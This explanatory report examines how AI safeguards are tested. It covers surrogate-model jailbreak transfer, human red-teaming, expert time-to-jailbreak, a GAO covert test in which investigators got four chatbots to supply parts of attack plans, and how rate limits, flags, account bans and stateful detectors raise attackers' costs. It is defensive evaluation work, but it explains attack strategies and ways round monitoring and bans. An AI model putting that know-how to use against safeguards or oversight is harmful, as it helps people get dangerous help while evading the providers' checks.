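In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) also built an open stand-in for the classifiers. The team, from FAR.AI, AISI and the University of Oxford, placed an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model, in a design they describe as inspired by Anthropic's. Their strongest classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose open model from Google, prompted with written instructions and a few worked examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a version of the same model that Google had trained to catch harmful content.

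A filter can look strong just because it blocks a lot. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers set each pipeline to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless questions, some of which models often refuse by mistake. They acknowledge that this rate would be too high for most products, so the test favored the defender.

They measured success mainly on ClearHarm, a set of requests about weapons. Any answer that complies with one of these requests has to contain information that could cause severe harm. Many older test sets include requests with an innocent reading, which a model can answer without giving much help to a criminal. They counted an answer as a success only if a grading model gave it full marks for being both specific and convincing.

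The best earlier black-box attack rewords requests using persuasion techniques. It never got past the Gemma 2 pipeline on ClearHarm, even with 40 attempts per request. The team's attack works through the layers in stages, and they tested it with two kinds of access.

| Attack | Success rate, by request | Access to the target | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier persuasion attack | 0% | Answers only | Not reported |
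| Staged attack, developed on the target | 71% | Answers, plus which layer blocked each attempt | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
| Staged attack, developed on a surrogate | 33% | Answers, plus tests on separate components to choose among candidates | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

A GPU-hour here means an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use widely. The costs cover only the final attacks and leave out the expense of trying other settings, which the researchers call considerable.

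The 71% result required no weights or scores, but it took a very large number of attempts. The published settings are 1,024 rounds, each comparing 16 candidates on a sample of 16 requests. That implies about 262,000 checks of the input classifier per run, or about five million over the 20 runs the team did before starting on the output classifier. These checks took only computing time on the team's own hardware, but on a commercial product they would be about eight times as many queries as AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers used. The result shows that the pipeline was breakable, but it is little evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with a realistic number of queries.

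The 33% result is closer to an outsider's position. The surrogate's classifiers used a different open model, Qwen3, and simpler instructions, and the attackers could see the classifiers' scores. The final attack took 40 queries to the target for each harmful request. McKenzie and colleagues present this as initial evidence that an attack is feasible with no access to the target pipeline. That is somewhat overstated, because they chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual components. They did this to save time, and they note that the candidates could be tested on the whole pipeline instead. An outsider would have to do that, which would take more queries.

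The gap between 71% and 33% also can't be attributed to the surrogate alone, because the two attacks differed in how long they searched and what feedback they received. Only the part of the transferred attack aimed at the classifiers was developed on a surrogate. To get past Qwen3-14B's own refusals, the attack used the existing persuasion method.

Neither percentage predicts a success rate against Anthropic's safeguards, because the classifiers in the open pipeline checked only complete answers, whereas Anthropic's output classifier checks each token as the model writes. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against such a classifier. But they report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, which suggests that the general approach is relevant to commercial systems even if this attack isn't.

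### What success and failure prove

When a transferred attack succeeds, the quality of the surrogate doesn't matter, because a reproducible jailbreak shows a weakness in the closed model's safeguards however someone found it. It can still be unclear whether the surrogate helped. Wu and colleagues found that their starting prompts, before any optimization, already worked on 16% to 40% of requests to a group of small open models. Their main comparison has no such baseline for the closed models, so some of the success on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini may have come from the starting prompts rather than the optimization.

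A successful attack may also get past a different safeguard from the one a tester cares about. Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on particular dangerous subjects. A transferred jailbreak that gets a model to write a scam email shows a weakness in its refusal training, but a classifier for biological weapons may never have been meant to stop that request.

A failed attack is much harder to interpret. In the main test by Hofer and colleagues, suffixes from open models worked on GPT-5 in fewer than 1% of attempts. The researchers also ran TAP, an automated search that uses the target's own responses. TAP succeeded in only about 5% of attempts, but at least one attempt worked for 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker goal. A tester who had tried only the suffixes might have concluded that GPT-5 was nearly immune.

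*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) shows that whether an attack transfers can depend on details such as the type of memory an agent uses. It tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The researchers developed the attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them on GPT-5, a larger model from the same developer. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one type of memory and from 85% to zero with another. The researchers think the second type requires more precise formatting, and they expect that attacks adapted to GPT-5 would do better. They did not test this because of the cost, which is also the usual reason for relying on transfer.

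Trying many methods helps, but they can all miss a weakness that a new method finds. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, every earlier attack tested on GPT-5 scored 0%, including a version of TAP, while the paper's new attack succeeded on 18.7% of requests.

### Could outsiders share a replica?

A failed transfer would be more informative if the tester could show that the attack was strong and the surrogate was a good copy. An open replica of a production safeguard could help with both. McKenzie and colleagues have published code for their pipeline, so other researchers can attack the same fixed system with full access and no risk of a ban. If an attack defeats the replica easily and then fails on the product, the tester can at least rule out a weak attack as the reason. Results from different teams would also be comparable, which is rarely true of tests on live products.

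It is hard to check that the replica resembles the product, because strong classifiers block so little ordinary traffic that the rate at which the two agree on it is almost meaningless. If each blocked one ordinary question in 200, and they never blocked the same one, they would still agree on 99% of questions. A useful comparison has to concentrate on borderline inputs, where a good replica and a bad one would give different answers.

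A replica that closely matches the product on borderline questions might still respond differently to attacks, which are unusual inputs by design. A better check would use attacks that played no part in building the replica and test whether the ones that work best on the replica also work best on the product. This requires some of the attacks to succeed on the product. If a safeguard blocks all of them, there is no ranking to compare, so the check is least informative for the products where it is most needed. A developer could solve this by comparing the two systems' internal scores and publishing how closely they match, but outsiders would have to trust the developer to do the comparison honestly.

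Developers also have a good reason not to give outsiders a close replica of their safeguards. A replica faithful enough to make an outsider's failed attack informative would be just as useful to a criminal preparing a successful one. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to keep safeguard components and closely related ones private, and to train on private data so that the safeguards differ from anything an attacker could download.

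A looser replica that copied the arrangement of the layers, but not the training data or the thresholds, would avoid some of this danger. Researchers could use it to find weaknesses in the design, such as an output classifier that never sees the question. They would still have to try the attack on the product to see whether the product has the same weakness.

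## What do human testers find, and how long does it take them?

A person who tests a chatbot by hand sends far fewer inputs than an automated search but is often more successful, as the October 2025 competition showed. Security specialists call this work human red-teaming, after the military exercise in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

### Why people need fewer queries

A person can read a refusal and work out what caused it, whereas an automated search usually reduces it to a number. Suppose the cooking assistant answers a request for a birthday cake by explaining that it can't help with desserts but could suggest a savory pie. The tester now knows that the model understood the request, classified cake as a dessert, and will still help with pastry. If the assistant instead starts writing the recipe and stops halfway through the ingredients, the model was probably complying until a filter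 on its output cut it off. In that case, looking for a more persuasive way to ask would waste time.

A reply like this can rule out several explanations at once. If a tester has eight possible explanations for a refusal, and each reply rules out half of those left, three replies are enough to find the right one. The tester also already knows things that a search has to find by trial and error, such as how people normally talk about cakes and which approaches have worked on other chatbots.

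In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in a program run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the safeguards, an average of between three and four each. For example, Meta's open model Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups to people who asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Someone who speaks one of these languages might try this within minutes, but software that changes a prompt one word at a time is unlikely ever to find it. The total is hard to interpret, because the government never published the report and outsiders can't see what the organizers counted as new.

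People lose much of this advantage against a filter that returns the same error every time, because the number of attempts then matters more than insight. Someone who typed one query a minute for eight hours a day would need 1,375 working days to send the 660,000 queries used in AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers.

### The 2024 study of human jailbreaks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of human testers with automated attacks. Most of its authors worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. In a multi-turn attack, the tester can react to each reply instead of putting everything into one message.

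The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and gave a human tester up to 30 minutes to get an answer to each one through a chat window. If the first tester failed, a second one tried. Another person and a language model then checked the claimed successes. The targets included models protected by the Circuit Breakers training method, and Cygnet, a proprietary system from Gray Swan AI.

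The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests. Reported success rates for automated single-message attacks against the same defenses were below 10%. Even when the researchers counted a request as broken if any of six automated attacks worked, the testers' success rate was 19 to 65 percentage points higher. The testers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that its developers had trained to forget it.

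The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, in which testers sent 2,912 messages, an average of 5.4 per jailbreak. Automated searches typically use hundreds or thousands of queries. The average excludes failed conversations and those that testers abandoned before restarting, so testers actually sent more messages per success.

The study does not show that people are better attackers than programs in general. The human testers could hold a conversation and the automated attacks could not, so part of the gap may have come from the format. Most targets were also small open models with research defenses, and they lacked the classifiers and account monitoring of a large commercial product.

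### Hours of expert work as a measure

The attack success rate is not very informative when skilled testers eventually get past almost every safeguard. AISI therefore also reports how long its experts had to work to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart, and AISI has given similar figures for other tests.

| Target | Help the testers were trying to get | Expert time |
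|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over seven hours |
| Another comparison, within one model | Biological misuse | About five hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| A ChatGPT model, 2026 | Hacking | About six hours |

The first two rows are the best evidence that safeguards have improved. The later model took about 40 times as much work as the earlier one, even though the testers had six more months of experience, which should have made them faster.

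The comparison within one model shows that the improvement was uneven. Developers aim their strongest classifiers at biological and chemical weapons, so other subjects may have little protection beyond refusal training. A company could truthfully report that experts needed five hours to break its safeguards, even if a user with a different purpose needed only 10 minutes. The figure for hacking suggests that at least one developer has since protected a second subject about as well, but it comes from a different model, so it can't show how much that developer's safeguards improved.

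All of these times depend partly on luck. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and a tester is as likely to succeed in any one minute as in any other. The chance that a particular one of the two takes at least r times as long as the other is then

1 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so chance alone would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in about one of every 43 comparisons. For five hours against 10 minutes, the figure is one in 31. If each time comes from a single search, real differences are still the more likely explanation, but "40 times harder" is a very rough estimate.

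The time per success also depends on whether you count testers who give up. Suppose ten people each spend up to ten hours on the cooking assistant. Three get a cake recipe, after two, four and six hours, and the other seven run out of time. The successful attempts took four hours on average, but the group worked for 82 hours in total, or about 27 hours per success. Both numbers are correct, but a developer would prefer the second and a critic the first.

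Public tests usually report the total time all participants spent, which doesn't show how long a successful attack took. In Anthropic's demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### What the hours leave out

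AISI employs people who break safeguards for a living, so a jailbreak that took them seven hours might take a beginner weeks, or a beginner might never find it. Nobody timed beginners on the same models. Seven hours is still an upper limit on the time needed by someone with similar skills, access and luck.

The time testers take to break a new model doesn't include the work they did on earlier ones. A tester who succeeds in 10 minutes may have reused an approach that took months to develop on older models. Ten minutes is then a fair estimate for a criminal who can find the same approach on a forum, but much too low for one who can't. A long time may mean that the safeguard is strong against all attacks, or only that the developer has blocked the testers' usual methods and they had to invent a new one.

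Tools have the same effect. If AISI used its automated attack on a new product, its recorded hours would cover only the new search, not the months spent developing the attack. Two testers could report the same hours even though one typed every message and the other supervised a program that sent thousands.

Testers may also have access that customers lack, such as the exemption from bans that AISI had when it tested its automated attack. An expert who can't be banned can try the most revealing question first, while an ordinary customer might have to be more cautious or might lose the account before finishing. Outsiders would find it more useful to know how long people take with normal accounts on a live product whose developer doesn't know about the test.

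### A covert test by the US Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, ran a test of this kind in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO released the results on November 18, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814).

GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the four most popular American chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), and the developers did not know about the test. The investigators used two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks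 During Testing* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. The published findings call the chatbots Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which chatbot gave which answers.

GAO's investigators encountered safeguards in all four chatbots, including refusals, the removal of information and the suspension of an account. They got around these with what GAO calls common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. It withheld its prompts and methods so that nobody could copy them.

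GAO then checked the information through its own research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". However, the investigators changed some of the checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Some answers contained errors, including inaccurate maps. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack and did not claim that an attack would succeed.

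The 12-hour limit and AISI's five to seven hours measure different things. AISI's experts sought a jailbreak that worked on many questions about biological weapons. GAO needed answers for one scenario per chatbot, on subjects where the safeguards may have been weaker. GAO's testers were auditors using familiar methods, though not typical members of the public. Kevin Walsh, who spoke for the project, directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity.

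### Too few trials to compare the companies

Anthropic objected that GAO had not given the chatbots the same task, so nobody could compare them. GAO agreed. It also agreed that its tests captured a single point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance.

Four trials can establish little about a success rate. If the investigators had a 50% chance of success with any given chatbot and scenario, they would still have succeeded in all four trials about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The same team could therefore have failed on many other combinations. Random assignment kept GAO from matching a chatbot with a scenario it was likely to fail, but with only one trial per chatbot, we can't tell whether a success came from a weak safeguard or an easy scenario.

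The type of account may also have mattered. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its moderation depends on the type of user, and that the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Users with free or foreign accounts might therefore have met stricter safeguards. This is a weak defense, though, because someone planning an attack in the United States could also buy a subscription.

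### No comparison with a web search

Anthropic's more serious objection was that GAO had not measured "uplift", the advantage a user gains from the AI over other sources. Measuring it would require a second group of investigators to attempt the same task in the same time using only a search engine. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to the lack of a baseline without a model.

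GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. That weakens the claim in its summary that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." The investigators measured how long the work took with chatbots but not without them, so the size of the time saving is an estimate, even if it is plausible.

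The objection matters for how much danger the chatbots add, but much less for whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI told GAO that under its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, a model should refuse when the context shows illegal intent, even if the same information would be fine in another conversation. By that standard, a model that helps someone plan a bombing has failed even if the same facts are available in a library.

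OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

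OpenAI has a point about the headlines, many of which said the chatbots had produced the plans. GAO's evidence better supports the narrower claim that each chatbot supplied usable parts of a plan. An experienced investigator can also notice and ask about gaps or errors in an answer that a less capable user might miss or not pursue. The result therefore reflects what the chatbot and a skilled person achieved together, which is the same difficulty as with expert hours.

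### Older models and OpenAI's replay

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the same of ChatGPT in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover a family of models, so they don't identify exactly which models GAO tested.

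As evidence of improvement, OpenAI sent the requests behind 325 responses it had reviewed to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that GAO's report did not independently verify it. According to FedScoop, OpenAI found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said that Astra refused the prompts that had led to them.

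Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, replaying a fixed list of attacks is a weak test of a safeguard. The investigators wrote their prompts for an older model and changed course when it refused, but in the replay nobody adapted the prompts when Astra refused. The replay is reasonable evidence that Astra handles these particular requests better. OpenAI would have to give GAO's investigators, or people like them, another 12 hours with Astra to find out whether it is harder to misuse.

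Replaying a conversation on a new model also creates a technical problem, because each message was written in response to the old model's previous answer. If the new model refuses the second message, the third may no longer make sense. The tester can insert the old model's answers to keep the conversation going, but then the new model is continuing a conversation that its own refusals might have stopped earlier. The press accounts don't describe how OpenAI dealt with this, and the choice could change the number of refusals considerably.

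The figures help explain why GAO and OpenAI could reach different conclusions from the same conversations. Walsh told an interviewer that a company he did not name had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company was probably OpenAI, since the number is so close to 325. It found that about a third of the answers were benign and a third were refusals, while others steered the user toward something less harmful. Walsh replied, "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

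If the three responses that OpenAI faulted were among the 325, its safeguards failed in fewer than 1% of attempts by its own count, yet GAO still got what it asked for. To give a user who made 325 attempts a 95% chance of getting nothing, a safeguard could fail on no more than about 1 in 6,300 attempts, assuming every attempt had the same independent chance of success. A real safeguard would need an even lower failure rate, because people learn from their failures. GAO may also have found some answers useful that OpenAI counted as benign, since harmless answers can contribute to a harmful plan.

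### Can anyone check GAO's result?

GAO's secrecy largely prevents others from reproducing its results. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify the findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI evidently had more detail, since it was able to replay the requests.

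GAO had good reason to keep its methods from the public. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all. But a private report to each company, with the full conversations, would not have carried the same risk, and it would have let Anthropic confirm or dispute the findings and fix whatever had gone wrong. Outside readers have to trust GAO's account of what the chatbots wrote and how useful it was.

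There are still reasons to trust the central finding. GAO sells no competing product and consulted outside experts. The companies had a reason and a chance to deny that their safeguards had failed, but the published accounts of their replies contain no such denial. Anthropic wrote that it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. OpenAI disputed where some details had come from but accepted that three responses fell short of its policies.

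### What the test establishes

In spring 2026, people with ordinary accounts could get past the safeguards of all four leading American chatbots in less than a day and obtain information useful for a serious attack. One success per chatbot is enough to support this claim, so the small number of trials does not weaken it. Newer models don't weaken it either, because it is about products the public was using at the time. The claim does not establish how often such attempts succeed, how the companies compare, or how much more dangerous a chatbot makes an attacker.

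GAO's test also covered account monitoring, which outside tests rarely do. The investigators faced the same refusals, filters and monitoring that each company applied to its customers that spring, and the companies could not prepare for the test. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. The layers meant to stop the information from reaching the user all failed in the same test.

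The layers that act afterward did respond in some cases. Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, although GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Another company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended and GAO already had the information.

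## How far do rate limits, flags and account bans stop an attack?

AISI's 660,000-query search drew many flags, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, but its accounts were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer would face three limits. A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send per minute or per day, which limits the attacker's speed. The price per query limits how many queries the attacker can afford in total. The provider's system also flags inputs and outputs that look like misuse, and the provider bans the account after enough flags, which limits how often one identity can get caught.

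Rate limits, query prices and account bans stop different attacks, because an attacker can wait out a rate limit and pay for more queries, but has to find a new identity after a ban.

### A worked example

Rate limits differ between providers, plans and models, so the figures here are only illustrative. A search the size of AISI's would take 660 days at 1,000 queries a day, or about nine days at 50 queries a minute. AISI's search cost about $330, so price would hardly matter.

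For bans, suppose that half the queries draw a flag and that the provider closes an account after ten flags. The number of accounts the search uses up is then

accounts = queries × share flagged / flags allowed = 660,000 × 0.5 / 10 = 33,000

Both assumptions are guesses, and the result depends on them. If the provider allowed 100 flags, the search would use up 3,300 accounts. If instead nine in ten queries were flagged, it would use up 59,400.

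The table applies the same assumptions to smaller attacks from earlier sections. The expert sends one query a minute for eight hours. The last row covers the transferred attack in *STACK*, which, once finished, needed 40 queries per harmful request.

| Attack | Queries | Time needed at 1,000 a day | Time needed at 50 a minute | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's search | 660,000 | 660 days | 9 days | 33,000 |
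| October 2025 search, one scenario | 800 | Less than a day | 16 minutes | 40 |
| One expert's working day | 480 | No added delay | No added delay | 24 |
| Finished attack from a surrogate, one request | 40 | Less than a day | Less than a minute | 2 |

Rate limits have little effect except on the largest search. A strict rule that bans an account after ten flags would be a nuisance even for the expert, who would lose an account every 20 minutes.

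Companies do not seem to have been strict enough to suspend accounts after ten flags during GAO's test in spring 2026. One company counted about a hundred refusals. If each had been a flag, the investigators would have lost about ten accounts on that chatbot alone under a ten-flag rule, but GAO reported only one suspension across all four chatbots. However, a refusal may not produce a flag, because a model can decline a request without any monitoring system recording it.

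False alarms are one reason for providers to be lenient. In the trial of Anthropic's newer classifiers, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a business whose software sends 1,000 harmless queries a day would get ten flags in 20 days, the same number that the search in the example would get in 20 queries. A provider could easily tell these two customers apart by the share of queries flagged, but not by the number of flags alone.

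### What a flagged query costs

Research on query-based attacks has mostly ranked them by the total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this leaves out the main expense of attacking a system that punishes misuse. They propose measuring

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the basic cost of sending one. Q_flagged is the number of queries the classifier labels as bad, including harmless pictures it mislabels but not bad pictures it misses. Each flagged query has an additional cost, c_flagged, such as a share of the cost of replacing a banned account.

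AISI's search cost $330 for 660,000 queries, or $0.0005 per query (c₀). If a replacement account costs $5 and lasts for ten flags, each flag costs 50 cents, 1,000 times as much as a query. If half the queries were flagged, the flags would cost $165,000, compared with $330 for the queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured both numbers for several decision-only attacks on image classifiers, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. They then redesigned some of the attacks to draw fewer flags, though the redesigned versions need more harmless queries. The table shows what each attack typically needed to fool ResNet-50 with the same overall amount of change to the image. The total for the redesigned attack is calculated from the increase they report.

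| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | About 1.7 million | 686 |

The four original attacks rank in the same order whether we count total queries or flags. The redesigned version of OPT, however, needs by far the most queries in total but draws the fewest flags.

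The redesigned OPT attack triggers 267 fewer flags than HopSkipJump but needs almost 1.7 million more queries, so it is better for an attacker only if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 6,000 ordinary queries. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that avoiding a flag is worth between 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary queries. The redesigned attack might therefore be worthwhile on some platforms, although the researchers consider this type of attack likely impractical.

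An attack called RayS, which limits the change to each pixel instead of the overall change, gave a clearer result. The test used 200 pictures and a commercial filter for nudity and adult content. The original version needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. The redesigned version needed 311, of which the filter flagged 79. The redesign therefore adds 86 queries and avoids 93 flags, which helps an attacker if avoiding a flag matters at least about as much as saving an ordinary query.

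Meta's rules at the time restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Counting seven violations per account, Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that attacking a single picture would take about 25 accounts with the original attack and 12 with the redesigned one. Those figures somewhat overestimate the number of bans, because an account can be used again after a one-day restriction.

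Transfer attacks also look better when flags are taken into account than when attacks are ranked by success rate alone. An attacker can develop an attack on a surrogate model without drawing any flags from the target. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that such attacks succeed less often, but when being flagged has serious consequences for the attacker, an attack that draws few flags and has a modest chance of success may be the better choice.

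### Detection across queries

A provider can also compare queries with one another. An attacker searching for an input that works sends long runs of nearly identical queries. Few ordinary customers do that, so the sequence might look suspicious even if no single query does.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for image classifiers built on this principle. The detector keeps a history of each account's pictures. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, which are similar for pictures that look alike. For each new picture, the detector calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The paper sets the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would set off the detector.

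Two existing attacks ran to the end against the detector, and each detection would have got one of the attacker's accounts banned. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues used an average of 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack used 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, so the detector increased the number of accounts an attacker needed but didn't stop the attacks. Both set off about one detection every 51 queries. Since the detector has to compare each picture with 50 earlier ones, it caught the attacks almost as early as it could.

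Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector with queries designed to look less alike. This weakened the detector but didn't defeat it, and the disguised versions of the label-only attack still set off at least 100 detections on average. By design, the detector can't detect an attack that someone develops on a surrogate model.

Checking each account's history separately is a weak defence against an attacker with many accounts. *Blacklight*, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), assumes such an attacker, who can also send millions of queries. It compares each new picture with earlier ones from all accounts.

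To do this quickly, Blacklight reduces every picture to a "fingerprint", a small set of codes computed from parts of the picture. A slightly altered copy produces mostly the same codes, but nobody can practically work backward from a code to the picture. When a new fingerprint overlaps enough with an old one, the system rejects the query, so the attacker gets no answer to learn from, even from a new account.

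Blacklight detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. When attackers continued after the first detection, their success rate fell to 0%. Attackers who persisted in the same way against the detector by Chen and colleagues succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, ran this comparison.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that known attacks can now bypass Blacklight. It adds that a harmless series of similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera, can set off both early detectors.

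That second problem is likely to be worse for language. Many businesses put the same long instructions in front of every customer question, so thousands of harmless queries differ by only a few words. But two harmful requests can ask for the same thing in completely different words. Li and colleagues tested only pictures and left language to future work.

### Batch-level monitoring

AISI recommends batch-level monitoring as a defense against its own attack. Besides similarity, this monitoring can use the share of an account's queries that are flagged, the timing of its traffic, and signs that several accounts belong to the same person.

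The share of an account's queries that are flagged is very informative when an attack draws many flags. If flags fell at random on 0.05% of queries, the chance of five or more in ten queries would be less than one in 100 trillion. Real flags aren't random, since a virologist will draw far more than a tax accountant. But an account with that many flags in ten queries would deserve a closer look long before it had sent a thousand, let alone 660,000.

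Anthropic's investigations of model copying show that a provider can link accounts run by the same operation. The company says several Chinese developers trained models on Claude's answers without permission. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 accounts shared one fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to attribute them all to a single operation. Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks* reports that in an earlier case the company found accounts with synchronized traffic and shared payment methods.

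These operations were very large and repetitive, but a person who sends 40 queries, or works by hand for a day, leaves much less for a provider to find. Batch-level monitoring therefore works best against automated search on the live product and worst against attacks prepared elsewhere.

### How a safety case counts bans

A developer who claims that account bans reduce risk has to estimate by how much. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

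The developer hires a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many requests each member fulfills in how much time. The developer does not actually ban the testers, because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would vary more. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time:

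time counted = time spent working + (number of would-be bans × delay per ban)

A separate "ban evaluation" estimates how long a ban delays an attacker. A second red team tries to get past the provider's identity checks and open new accounts, and the developer measures how long this takes. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team can't use but a criminal could.

The result goes into an "uplift model", which estimates how much risk the AI system adds. For a person who needs answers to r requests, the model assumes

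p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests the person would make per day without safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days r requests would take at that rate. E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards, including delays from bans. p_pre is the chance of causing serious harm after a given time without safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. With safeguards, the person needs more time to reach the same chance of causing serious harm.

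Delay reduces risk because some people give up. The model calculates

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to continue. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded system and subtracts the risk if the system did not exist. Experts estimate a, D, f and the chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities inform p_pre and Q, and the red team's results supply E.

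Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs 30 answers and gets two a day, so it takes 15 days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards adds five days of work and triggers ten bans. Suppose also that half of the people still trying give up every 20 days, and that anyone who gets all 30 answers succeeds.

| Delay per ban | Total time | Share of people who continue long enough |
|---|---|---|
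| None | 20 days | 50% |
| One hour | 20.4 days | 49% |
| Three days | 50 days | 18% |

The second and third rows have the same number of bans. Almost all of the benefit of banning depends on how hard it is to get another account, so the safety case includes identity checks as well as bans.

At $5 each, the 33,000 accounts in the earlier example would cost $165,000, far more than the novice's $30,000 budget. They would fit the budget only if each cost less than about 90 cents.

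Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It suits projects that need many answers over several weeks, and they say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. The argument also depends on each novice having to get past the safeguards separately. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can skip the search for one and avoid most of the bans that come with it. In their example simulation, risk crossed the acceptable level three months after such a jailbreak appeared, while the developer had committed to respond within one month. Both periods are assumptions chosen to illustrate the reasoning, so they don't predict how long a real company would have.

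### Do bans mainly stop honest testers?

A university researcher usually works under one name and needs the account for other projects. Giving false details to replace a banned account would probably break the provider's terms. That wouldn't deter an organized group, and if the group can replace accounts cheaply, bans could prevent most of the testing but little of the misuse.

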